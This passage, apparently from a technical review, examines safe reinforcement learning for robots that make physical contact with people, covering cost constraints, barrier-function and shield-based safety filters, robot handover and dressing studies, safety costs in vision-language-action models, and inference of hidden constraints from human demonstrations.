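Discounting adds another distortion. With γ = 0.99, a blow at step 60 counts 55% as much as the same blow at the start, so a policy can reduce its recorded cost by delaying the blow. A designer who wants every contact to count equally should leave the cost undiscounted.

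The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between limits on expected cost, limits on the probability of a violation, and limits that must hold in every state. To limit probability, the designer can set the cost to 1 when the force exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, which makes the average cost equal to the violation rate. A low rate per handover can still mean a substantial risk per shift. If a robot makes 400 handovers in a shift and each has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance of at least one violation is about 33%. A probability limit also treats all violations as equally bad, whether the force is 141 N or 1,000 N.

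Conditional value at risk takes severity into account by averaging the worst outcomes. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, describe its use as a constraint. For a cost X and a level α, it is

CVaR_α(X) = min over ν of { ν + E[ max(0, X − ν) ] / (1 − α) }

At α = 0.95 this is the average of the worst 5% of contacts, which gives the 80 N in the table. But if the robot pressed with 200 N in only 0.1% of contacts, the measure would fall to 4 N, because harmless contacts would make up most of the worst 5%. Raising α includes fewer harmless contacts in the average but also leaves fewer contacts from which to estimate the risk.

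The rates of rare events are hard to estimate. If a policy strikes hard in 2% of contacts, a batch of 100 contacts has a 13% chance of including no hard blows, and the Lagrangian method would then lower the penalty on them. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 contacts without a violation. Ramirez and colleagues add that a policy can satisfy a constraint in training and violate it on new data. Training with a simulated hand that never closes or pulls away is likely to cause this problem.

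Sootla and colleagues instead aim to keep every attempt within its budget. They add the remaining budget z to what the policy senses, starting from d and updating it at each step:

z_new = (z − cost of this step) / γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The policy can then act more cautiously when little budget remains. Once z falls below zero, the task cost becomes infinite in theory and a large number n in practice. The practical version approaches the ideal one as n grows. With any fixed n, however, a rare enough violation can still pay, just as it can with a penalty. The method suits a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of firm touches in a shift.

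For peak force, the natural requirement is a limit at every step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as h(x_t) ≤ 0 for all t and learns a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and requires the probability of ever reaching a failure state to be exactly zero, on the grounds that ordinary constrained formulations can permit rare catastrophic failures. It uses a safety filter to meet this requirement.

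### Barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how much safety margin is left. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at their boundary and negative outside, and allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what remains of it. It therefore never falls below h(0)·e^(−αt), where h(0) is the margin at the start, and a system that starts safe stays safe.

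Suppose that the robot arm is a distance s from a stationary hand, approaches it at speed v, can brake at a rate b and may touch it at a speed of at most v_c. The arm can still slow down in time if v² − 2bs is no more than v_c², so a suitable margin is

h = v_c² + 2bs − v²

As the arm moves, s shrinks at the rate v, and v changes with the commanded acceleration u. Putting both into the barrier condition gives

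u ≤ −b + αh / (2v)

For example, suppose an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared and may touch the hand at up to 0.2 metres per second. With α = 10 per second, the condition lets the arm accelerate at up to 3.9 metres per second squared when it is 20 centimetres from the hand. At 10 centimetres, the arm has to brake at 0.1 metres per second squared or more. At about 5 centimetres, the margin reaches zero and the arm must brake as hard as it can. If the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it.

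The choice of h determines whether the filter works. If h were the force limit minus the measured force, the filter would allow any speed before contact, because the measured force would stay at zero. If the arm then touched a hand of the stiffness that ISO/TS 15066 assumes, 75 N/mm, at 0.8 metres per second, the force would initially rise by 60 N per millisecond. The filter would have less than five milliseconds to respond before the force reached the 280 N limit for a blow.

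This is a simple case of a difficulty that Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey. The equations of motion change abruptly when contact begins or when sticking turns into sliding, and a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid at that point, so a designer may need a separate function for each kind of contact.

### A stopping move in reserve

Another kind of filter lets the robot move only if it already has a safe way to stop. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, built such a filter, the SARA shield, which repeats these steps in every control cycle:

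1. Plan one short step towards the policy's target, followed by a complete braking move along the same path.
2. Calculate every position that the robot and each part of the person's body could reach in that time.
3. Wherever the two could meet, check that the robot's kinetic energy is below the limit for that body part and tool.
4. If the whole plan passes, carry out the short step and keep the braking move in reserve. Otherwise, carry out the braking move saved from the last plan that passed.

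The proof works by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. In each later cycle, it either takes a step that ends with a verified braking move or carries out a braking move that it verified earlier. Its safety therefore never depends on the policy choosing a sensible next action. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the shield interferes less if it runs more often than the policy, because it can check each small step of an action instead of rejecting the whole action.

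Earlier versions of the shield prevented any contact with a moving robot, which would rule out a handover into an open palm. Thumm and colleagues allow contact but distinguish between a free body part and one that the robot could trap. Their shield treats clamping as impossible if the gap between a robot part and a surface is wider than the body part, or if every point on the robot part is moving away from the surface. It also adds up the thickness of body parts that might be trapped together, such as two hands on a bench.

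For a hand struck by a sharp edge, the energy limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if the robot could clamp it. For a blunt surface, the limit is 0.49 joules in both cases. By the specification's spring formula, 0.49 joules corresponds to about 271 N at the hand, almost twice the 140 N limit for sustained clamping. The shield is designed to limit the initial peak of force. A separate reaction to contact has to relieve the pressure afterwards, because a stopped arm isn't safe if it is still pinning someone's hand.

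### What the proofs assume

A filter's proof applies to a model, so it protects a person only as far as the model is accurate. The designer first has to know how hard the robot can brake with its heaviest load, how far it can stray from the planned path, and what its effective mass is in each pose. Thumm and colleagues assume a known bound on the tracking error. If the gripper picks up an unexpectedly heavy part, the arm may overshoot the stopping point that the filter verified.

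The person's possible motion is harder to bound. Suppose the hand in the barrier example moves towards the arm as fast as the arm moves towards the hand. At the boundary, the condition then requires twice the braking the motors can deliver, so no command satisfies it. The designer has to account for the hand's highest speed from the start, when defining h. The SARA shield assumes the same 1.6 metres per second as speed and separation monitoring, and someone who lunges to catch a falling screw could exceed that.

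Thumm and colleagues' method also assumes that people don't actively move into harmful contact, so it counts only the robot's speed when calculating the energy of a contact, although it accounts for the person's movement when predicting where contact could happen. Yet a 0.6-kilogram hand moving at 1.6 metres per second carries about 0.77 joules on its own, more than the limit for a blunt contact. Thumm and colleagues criticise Haddadin and colleagues' earlier method for assuming a stationary person, but their own method keeps part of that assumption.

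If the limit is a force, stiffness matters, because by the spring formula a hand twice as stiff as assumed receives about 41% more force for the same energy. An energy limit taken directly from injury tests avoids converting between force and energy, but for sharp tools Thumm and colleagues take their limit from the pig's-foot experiments and assume that human skin behaves similarly.

The filter also needs the person's position and the age of that measurement. During a delay of 50 milliseconds, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 8 centimetres, and the filter must add that distance to the measured position. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system and assumed bounds on its error and delay. No such bounds apply to a camera when the gripper hides a hand from it. To detect clamping, the shield needs a map of every surface that could trap someone, so a box left on the bench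 can invalidate the proof. The shield uses 95th-percentile body sizes, so someone has to indicate when a larger person is nearby.

### Timid or jerky robots

Engineers often object that a filter worsens a robot's performance. If the policy keeps outputting unsafe movements, the filter keeps overriding them, and the arm may speed up and brake repeatedly on its way to the hand. Control engineers call this chattering. A cautious filter can also slow the arm, or stop it whenever someone reaches across the bench.

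Oh and colleagues prove a theorem about a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action would take the robot out of the largest possible set of safe states. They treat the filter as part of the environment during training and keep it in place afterwards. Safe actions pass through unchanged, so the filtered robot can do everything that any safe policy could do. The filter replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, so the robot can't gain by breaking the limit. An algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment therefore also finds the best safe policy. Every attempt during training is also safe if it starts in a safe state.

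*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that, in practice, a policy trained with the same approach learned from less data, stayed within its constraints during training and chattered less afterwards. The reduced chattering makes sense if chattering slows the task, because the policy then loses reward whenever the filter interrupts it. But Oh and colleagues' theorem concerns only the reward, so a policy that keeps relying on the filter can still be optimal if doing so doesn't reduce its reward. A designer who wants smooth motion therefore has to reward it, and can't safely remove the filter after training just because the policy rarely seems to need it.

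The theorem doesn't answer the complaint about excessive caution, because it assumes the most permissive filter possible. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method for computing such a filter doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables. A seven-joint arm already has fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint, without counting the person beside it. Designers therefore approximate the filter. A learned approximation may let unsafe actions through, while a conservative one blocks some safe actions and slows the robot.

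Better information about the person can recover much of the lost speed. By distinguishing free contact from clamping, the SARA shield let a simulated arm complete about 93% of its unfiltered path, compared with 59% for a filter that stopped the arm before any contact. The robot's caution is therefore partly due to missing information about where the person's hand is or what lies behind it.

As with a pain limit, training can push a policy to use all the energy a filter allows. A designer can keep the injury limit in the filter for accidents and give the learning algorithm a much lower limit for intended contact.

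## Learned policies tested in simulation and with people

Mulkana and colleagues used simulation to compare penalties and cost budgets on their robot arm, which reaches for a person's palm. They then added a safety filter and tested the arm with twelve people. The task is a demanding test of the theory because the robot has to touch a hand to succeed. Other teams have used learned policies in robots that dress people, hug them or keep out of their way. In 2026, several groups also added safety costs to much larger models that follow natural-language instructions.

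### Penalties and budgets on one task

The robot is a UR3e, a small arm from Universal Robots, with a two-fingered gripper. Mulkana and colleagues trained it with the SAC algorithm and a reward of up to four terms. Two of the terms are for reaching the hand and keeping the force low. A third, for jerk, is meant to discourage sudden changes between steps. (The printed formula adds this term instead of subtracting it, which would encourage such changes, so this is probably a mistake.) The fourth, for proximity, rewards long steps when the arm is far from the hand and gives almost no reward for them when it is close.

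Each version of the reward was scored over 1,000 simulated attempts. With the reach term alone, 52% of attempts exceeded 50 N. Adding the force term cut this to 13% and took no extra time. Doubling the weight of the force term made the arm overcautious. The jerk term evened out the arm's speed but still let it arrive too abruptly. With all four terms, only 0.2% of attempts exceeded 50 N, and the median peak force was below 10 N.

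The proximity term, which made the last difference, does not include force. The algorithm receives the force term only at contact, when the attempt is almost over, whereas the proximity term changes the value of every step on the way to contact. This fits the crash tests, in which robots reacted too late to soften a blow.

Mulkana and colleagues also trained two policies with standard methods for constrained learning, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of SAC:

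| Method | Successful attempts | Time | Mean force | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-term reward | 87.17% | 0.50 s | 9.90 N | 1 | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33.33% | 0.35 s | 6.09 N | 7 | 2.41% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 1.08 s | 14.77 N | 1 | 0.20% |

CPO had the lowest mean force, 6 N, but the most violations. The standard deviation of its forces was 44 N. Because forces can't be negative, the mean squared force can't exceed the highest force times the mean force, so at least one contact must have exceeded 320 N. A limit on average force would have favoured CPO, even though it struck hardest.

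The counts and rates in the comparison don't match, since one violation in 1,000 attempts is 0.1% and seven are 0.7%. Counting only the successful attempts gives about 0.1%, 2.1% and 0.2%, which are closer to the reported rates but still don't match them. The violation counts are also small. If two methods were equally safe, eight violations would split at least as unevenly as seven to one about 7% of the time.

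The four-term reward caused as many violations as the Lagrangian method, so the comparison doesn't show that penalties are safer than budgets. It was clearly better at completing the task, but tuning may explain some of that advantage, because Mulkana and colleagues tried five versions of their reward and describe no similar tuning for the other two methods.

### Twelve people and 360 handovers

When Mulkana and colleagues added random variation to the policy's actions in simulation, the arm sometimes jolted late in its approach. They concluded that the policy alone could not guarantee safety, so on the physical robot they smoothed its commands and added the filter that caps the gripper's kinetic energy.

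Each participant held out five objects, including a screw, a cube and a cylinder, in two hand positions, three times each. A sensor in the robot's wrist recorded the force 250 times a second. The force stayed below 10 N in all 360 handovers, below 7 N in 95% of them and below 3 N in most. These forces are gentle, although the most sensitive of Fraunhofer's volunteers felt pain at 9.2 N when a small metal block pressed into a clamped palm. Forces were highest with the cylinder and the screw and lowest with the cube.

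None of the 360 handovers exceeded the limit, but they were not independent, because each person contributed 30 of them with the same hand and the same habits. If they had been independent, the result would show with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 0.8%. At that rate, a robot that makes 400 handovers in a shift could still exceed the limit three times a shift. At the other extreme, if violations depend only on the person, the trial amounts to 12 observations and would rule out, with the same confidence, only that more than about 22% of people are at risk. The statistical analysis may cover even fewer people, since its degrees of freedom fit eight participants instead of twelve, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

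The highest force was less than a fifth of the limit, which is reassuring but doesn't show up in a count of violations. A contact of 50 N would be far above anything the sensor recorded. It is still unclear what would happen under other conditions.

Mulkana and colleagues told participants to act cautiously, and some made small adjustments by hand to complete the pickup. They may have needed to, because in 30 separate reaching tests the arm missed its target by an average of 4.2 centimetres along its least accurate axis, and only half of the reaches ended within a centimetre of the target. A person who moves a hand the last few centimetres to meet the gripper also controls the force of the contact. A worker who is looking at something else, or who has already done the pickup 300 times that day, may be less careful.

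### What the energy cap allows

Mulkana and colleagues state that their filter keeps the contact force within 50 N. They reason that force depends on how quickly momentum changes, so a cap on kinetic energy also caps the force. But the force also depends on the stiffness of the hand, which they leave out. With the stiffness given in ISO/TS 15066, their cap allows about 130 N on a free hand and 210 N on a clamped one.

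Keeping within 50 N under the same assumptions would take a much lower cap:

| Hand | Energy cap for 50 N | Top speed of gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.042 J | 0.30 m/s |
| Clamped | 0.017 J | 0.19 m/s |

The present filter allows 0.80 metres per second in both cases. It also assumes a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms, roughly the mass of the gripper alone. If the arm behind the gripper raises the effective mass to 3 kilograms, the kinetic energy at the same speed is 0.97 joules, and the force on a clamped hand is about 380 N.

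Zanella and colleagues point out that the collision model uses the robot's speed relative to the person, so the hand's own movement matters too. If a free hand rises at 0.5 metres per second to meet a gripper moving at the cap, the force increases from about 130 to 215 N. An arm at rest against a hand has no kinetic energy, so it can keep pressing as hard as its motors allow without triggering the filter.

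The measured forces were low mainly because the arm was moving slowly at contact. In the two-mass model, a force of 10 N on a free hand corresponds to a contact speed of about 6 centimetres per second, less than a tenth of what the filter allows. The low forces are therefore mostly due to the trained policy and the participants' care. The fleshy palm is probably also softer than the specification's single value for the hand implies.

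The sensor may also have missed part of the force. In the model, a blow to a free hand lasts about 7 milliseconds, and the sensor took a reading every 4 milliseconds, so it could have skipped the peak. It also sits behind the gripper, where it doesn't register the part of the blow that goes into slowing the gripper. Running the arm at its maximum permitted speed into a device that factories use for contact tests, once with the device free to move and once with it against a bench, would show what the filter guarantees.

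### Filters that verify each movement

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) took a stricter approach, requiring the robot to stop before a person could touch it. Their safety filter, an early version of the SARA shield, kept a verified braking move in reserve. The policy chose new joint positions five times a second, and the filter checked the movement 250 times a second. They trained one policy with the filter on throughout and compared it with another trained without it.

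The simulated robot had six joints and stood on a table. The person beside it was a motion-capture recording of someone who walks up to the table and uses a wrench. In one experiment, the robot had to reach random positions. It collided with the person in about 20% of attempts without the filter, which prevented every collision in which the robot was moving. The robot reached the target about 65% of the time with or without the filter. About 10% of the filtered attempts ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary robot. The remaining filtered attempts ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the target.

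In a second experiment, Thumm and Althoff placed the person directly in the robot's shortest path. The unfiltered policy collided in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter of later attempts. It never learned to go around the person, even when the researchers added a large penalty for collisions. The filtered policy did learn to go around. A collision ended the attempt, so the filter probably helped by letting the robot continue long enough to find a detour.

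The absence of collisions mainly confirms that the software implemented the proof correctly under the proof's assumptions. The filter received the simulated person's position, and the person never exceeded the filter's assumed maximum speed. All the human movement came from a single recording, which the researchers shifted by up to 20 centimetres and delayed by up to a second. The recorded person also couldn't react to the robot by hesitating, stepping back or reaching out to see what it would do.

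The later version of the shield permits gentle contact, and Thumm and colleagues tested it on more varied movements. They recorded six people who stacked blocks, solved a puzzle, drove screws and assembled parts while the robot stood still. Then they simulated a robot moving along a fixed path through the same space and measured how much of the path it completed under each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Share of path completed |
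|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop just before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| Allow contact, but treat all of it as clamping | 82.3% |
| Allow contact, and distinguish free contact from clamping | 92.6% |

Most of the gain over the stopping filter came from allowing contact at all, and a smaller part came from distinguishing the two kinds of contact. The results were similar when a user worked beside a physical robot: 93.7% for the full shield and 55.9% for the stopping filter. The robot followed a scripted path in these tests, so they show how well the shield works but not what a learned policy would do with the extra freedom.

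Thumm and colleagues checked the force on a clamped body part by driving the robot into a certified measuring device. They made five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none exceeded its limit. The palm-reaching arm has not had this kind of test. Under their limits, its cap of 0.30 joules would be acceptable for a blunt gripper, but for a clamped hand it is about 3 times the limit for a thin sheet, 6 times the limit for a wedge and 15 times the limit for a sharp edge.

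Their test of free contact is weaker. The robot struck a pendulum that stood in for an arm or hand, and the researchers calculated the pendulum's energy from the height of its swing. They treated this figure as the maximum energy the robot could have had, but by conservation of energy it is the minimum, because the robot may keep some of its energy or lose some in the impact. The test does show that the pendulum received less energy than the limit.

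### Dressing a person

A robot that pulls a sleeve over someone's arm touches them for most of a minute, through cloth that can snag. Speed was also a problem in *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019), where the policies had six seconds to put a hospital gown on a simulated person. Maximising the reward often made them move faster than would be desirable on a physical robot, so the researchers tried slowing the commands down after training.

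Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, trained a dressing policy in simulation using images only, because simulators did not reproduce the forces of cloth on a body accurately enough. They then collected 264 dressing trials from 11 people and used them to train a second network, which predicts the force that a movement will cause. At each step, the robot combines the two:

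1. Sample a set of possible movements, most of them from the dressing policy.
2. Predict the force that each would cause.
3. Discard those above 5.4 N.
4. Carry out the remaining movement that the policy rates most likely. If none remains, carry out the one with the lowest predicted force.

In about 4% of steps, no movement passed the test, so the method does not guarantee that the robot stays within the limit. A separate rule ended the trial if the force exceeded 15 N.

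The evaluation included ten other people and 240 trials with a hospital gown and a cardigan. The method covered 81% of the arm on average, compared with 71% for the same policy without force predictions. Limiting the force improved coverage because simulated garments stretch and slide more easily than real ones, so the policy without force predictions had not learned to deal with a sleeve that catches, and it kept pulling.

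The force exceeded the threshold by 0.089 N on average over time, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 N for the two alternatives. This average can be low even if the robot briefly pulls hard. A robot that pulled with 14.3 N for 1% of the trial and stayed below the 5.4 N threshold the rest of the time would also average 0.089 N.

Sun and colleagues also explain why they didn't use constrained reinforcement learning. They tested it by training in one simulator and continuing in a second, which stood in for the real world. A Lagrangian method needed 8,278 attempts in the second simulator and covered 52% of the arm, while their own method needed 225 and covered 74%. At 50 seconds each, 8,278 attempts on real people would take about 115 hours, so learning about force from a few hundred trials is a large practical advantage.

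Participants in that study had to hold their arms still. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier method in simulations with large arm movements, where it lost its advantage. It covered 37% of the upper arm, compared with 36% for the policy without force predictions. Predicting the force of the next pull requires predicting where the arm will be, which the robot can't do if the person suddenly reaches for a pocket.

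They fed the measured force directly into the policy and penalised excessive force during a second round of training. In simulation, a second round on 204 attempts raised coverage to 64%. The policy for the physical robot learned from 192 trials with eight people. Another twelve people then copied arm movements from videos or improvised in 264 trials. In the 168 trials that used the new policy, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average, and participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate.

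The robot took about a second to choose each step, so the person's arm could move a long way before the policy responded. Until then, the person depended on a conventional controller that let the robot yield when pushed, and on a rule that stopped the trial when the force reached 18 N. Both dressing studies tested their robots only on adults under 40. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people who need help dressing are likely to be older, and expect their force model to work for older people if it is retrained on their data.

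### Large models with safety costs

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that receives camera images and an instruction, such as "take the screw", and outputs robot movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) calls RT-2 a turning point because its developers trained one network on both web data and robot demonstrations. Such a model may recognise a hand it has never seen before, but that training sets no limit on how hard the robot may press on that hand.

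The SafeVLA training method adds safety costs to such a model through constrained reinforcement learning. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that this kind of training cut the total cost of safety violations by 83.6% in tasks where a robot moves around and handles objects, and slightly raised the success rate. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training makes safety a soft objective, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary once the robot is running. It instead adds a constraint layer on top of an existing model, without retraining.

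Newer methods try to improve the training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns from images to estimate which situations the robot can still get out of safely. Training maximises the reward within those situations and teaches recovery near their limits, so the algorithm doesn't constantly trade reward against safety cost. On five benchmarks, ShieldVLA cut the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the robot inside a learned video model that predicts the next images and the risk of a collision. The robot can then learn from predicted collisions, provided the predictions are correct.

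*VLA-Stem* (2026) leaves the large model unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a small second policy that adjusts the robot's movements near obstacles. In six simulated settings, the robot completed 52.8% of its tasks without a collision, compared with 23.7% for the best competing safety method. The researchers also found fewer collisions on a physical robot. But the robot still failed or hit something in nearly half of its attempts in simulation, so it is far from ready to work beside people without another safeguard.

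These percentages don't measure force on a human body. A total cost can fall by 83.6% because the robot bumps into things less often, even if the remaining contacts are as hard as before. *ShieldVLA* gets its safety scores from a model that analyzes images, and a gripper resting on a palm looks much the same at 5 N as at 50 N. Hao and colleagues also used such a model to judge how far the dressing had progressed, but they based the force penalty on sensor readings.

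Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of recordings of failed or nearly harmful contact. The models also still misjudge which force or part of a surface an instruction refers to. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, safety benchmarks also lag behind the models' abilities. The survey of robot hands found no standard for the pinching and crushing hazards of multi-fingered hands, and it describes practical systems that combine a learned policy with fixed limits on speed and force. For the handover into a palm, the large models may help the robot find the hand and recognise the screw, but the force limit still has to come from another source.

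### Simulated bodies and borrowed limits

Training in simulation requires a simplified model of the person, and researchers simplify in different ways. The agents in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) learn handovers from recordings of real people passing each other a baton that measured their grip. The movements are therefore realistic, but each simulated hand is a point with mass and no arm attached. This is useful for learning when to let go of an object, but it can't show what happens when a wrist reaches the end of its range or a bench stops the hand from moving away.

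*VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) gives a humanoid robot a simulated partner whose body follows a recorded movement but reacts physically when the robot touches it. The reward favours forces within a comfortable band and penalises contact by parts of the robot that shouldn't touch the person. Because the band has a lower limit, the robot learns to touch firmly enough for the person to feel it. A second policy, meant for use on the robot, then learns by imitating the first, so how well it preserves the gentle touch depends on how accurately it imitates.

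Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, attached virtual springs to the shoulders, elbows and hands of a simulated humanoid to imitate a person who resists its movement or pulls it along. They used springs because they found the simulator's own contact forces noisy and uncoordinated across the arm. The stiffest spring was 250 newtons per metre, a hundredth of the chest stiffness in ISO/TS 15066. That is reasonable for a slow hug, in which the whole body gives way, but the training includes no impacts with anything as stiff as a breastbone.

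A simulator can also reward behaviour that fails in reality. When Lin and colleagues trained their block-pushing arm without force or touch sensors, it learned to tumble the block to the target or shove it hard enough that it slid there on its own. The same shove would push a person hard. Both methods worked in simulation, but a slight change in conditions could make them fail on a physical robot. All versions of the policy succeeded much less often on the real arm, although force sensing made the drop smaller.

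Slow movement hides many of these problems, so good results with people don't necessarily mean that a team has solved them. In *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot arm learns when to be stiff and when to yield, and hands a stationery organiser to a seated participant. The basic movement covers about 88 centimetres in 10 seconds, an average of about 9 centimetres per second. At that speed, the first touch would be fairly gentle with almost any policy.

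The studies also chose very different limits, for very different reasons:

| Study | Person in simulation | People in physical tests | Limit | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulkana and colleagues | Flat plate of 0.5 kg | 12 | 50 N | Two papers on modelling contact forces |
| Sun and colleagues | Body with a still arm | 11 for force data, 10 for evaluation | 5.4 N, with a stop at 15 N | Forces in successful dressing trials |
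| Hao and colleagues | Body with a still arm | 8 for training data, 12 for evaluation | Stop at 18 N | Attributed to Sun and colleagues |
| Lu and colleagues | Virtual springs | Demonstrations of hugging and other assistance | 5 to 15 N | Comfort studies and ISO/TS 15066 |
| Thumm and Althoff | One motion recording | None | No contact with a moving robot | Robot safety standard |
| Thumm and colleagues | Recordings of six people | User beside a physical robot | 0.02 to 2 J, by body part, tool and type of contact | Robot safety standard and tests on pigs' feet |

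Some of these limits have a weak basis. Hao and colleagues cite the earlier dressing study for their 18 N limit, but that study stopped at 15 N. Sun and colleagues chose 5.4 N because successful and safe trials had produced similar forces, and because they thought it would be comfortable. Their participants later agreed, giving a median comfort rating of 6 out of 7. This is one of the few limits in the table that researchers checked by asking the people concerned.

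Lu and colleagues give the most detailed justification for their force limit. Spread over 16 square centimetres, a typical contact area in a hug, 5 to 15 N is a pressure of 3 to 9 kilopascals. Studies of children's hugs measured less than 7 kilopascals for a soft hug and about 18 for a strong one, and rehabilitation researchers recommend staying below 13 for comfort. Even on a quarter of a square centimetre, 15 N produces 60 N/cm², half of the specification's limit for the chest. That limit comes from the disputed Mainz pressures, so the margin may be smaller than it looks. The force limit is also a target that the policy learns to imitate in training, and the trained policy can miss it.

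Because pain thresholds differ so much between people, it matters how easily an operator can change a limit. The palm-reaching arm's 50 N limit is part of its reward, so an engineer would have to retrain the policy to change it. The dressing robot applies its threshold only when it selects a movement, and the hugging robot's policy receives the current limit as an input. An operator could therefore lower either limit for a sensitive person within seconds, but would first need to know what that person's limit is.

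## Inferring limits from what people do and say

Operators and designers have to infer some limits from people because no table lists them. For example, an operator may want a gentler limit for one sensitive worker, or a designer may want the robot to keep the point of a screw away from a palm. People reveal such limits in how they do a task themselves, how they react to a robot, and what they have written about injuries.

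### Hidden rules in recorded behaviour

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers hidden constraints from the behaviour of people who respect them. Given recordings of people doing a task and a known reward, it looks for constraints that would explain why they passed up options with a higher reward.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a "maximum-entropy" model, which assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes don't. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still builds on the same formula for the probability of a path ξ:

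P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

R(ξ) is the total reward of the path, and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible paths. A constraint removes paths from that sum, so the remaining paths become more likely.

Suppose someone can carry a screw to a colleague's hand by a direct path that passes close to the colleague's face, worth 10 points, or by a detour worth 8. If no rule forbids the direct path, the chance of a detour is e⁸ / (e¹⁰ + e⁸), or about 12%, and the chance of ten detours in a row is about 6 in 10 billion. If a rule forbids the direct path, the detour is the only option, so its probability is 1. Ten detours in a row are therefore more than a billion times as likely with the rule as without it.

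That ratio depends on how closely people pursue the reward. Scobee and Sastry describe this with a parameter β that multiplies the reward R. With β = 0.1, people take the detour 45% of the time even without a rule, so ten detours are only about 3,000 times as likely with a rule as without one.

A real task has many possible constraints, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds them one at a time:

1. Calculate how likely each path would be without any hidden constraint.
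2. List candidate constraints, each of which forbids one situation, one action or one feature, such as passing close to a face.
3. Discard every candidate that would forbid something a demonstrator did.
4. From the rest, add the one that rules out the largest share of the expected paths.
5. Recalculate, and repeat until another constraint barely improves the match between predicted and recorded behaviour.

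Without a stopping rule, the algorithm would forbid everything that nobody did, because that always fits the recordings best. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another remedy, a penalty on the number of constraints. Adding constraints one by one can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the resulting set rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

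In a test of the method, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle had already shown which routes people prefer. The algorithm divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It also mistakenly inferred obstacles in three empty squares.

A comparison like the one with an empty floor would also help with handovers. An engineer could record people putting screws into a tray and then into a colleague's palm. Anything that slows them equally in both cases, such as the weight of their own arm, would cancel out, and the remaining difference would be due to the palm. Without such a baseline, the method can't distinguish what people must not do from what they can't do. Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint deliberately covers both. Their examples are a road's speed limit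 and the maximum acceleration a car's engine allows.

### Constraints learned by neural networks

A list of candidate constraints is impractical for a robot arm whose position and speed vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, and later methods replace the list with an adjustable function that estimates whether an action is allowed. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual training as alternating between training a policy under the current guess at the constraint and adjusting that guess to make the demonstrations more likely. Training ends when the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

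According to the same paper, these methods usually assume a known reward because different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same recordings equally well. Someone who lowers a screw slowly might be obeying a limit on force, or might just dislike hurrying.

Recent papers use the inferred constraint in different ways. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish the situations that experts enter from those that a learned policy enters, and uses the result to build a safety filter. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a function that estimates how likely an action is to be "safe", meaning similar to what the experts did. An action can therefore look unsafe merely because it is unfamiliar, for example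 because the worker is wearing a bulky glove.

Many of these methods also let the policy explore during training, so it may break the limit it is supposed to learn. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by exploring only in a learned model:

1. Train a network on the demonstrations to predict what each action leads to.
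2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration and change its actions slightly at random.
3. Predict the reward of the changed version.
4. If it is higher than the demonstrator's, label the changed version as probably forbidden, and train the constraint on that label.

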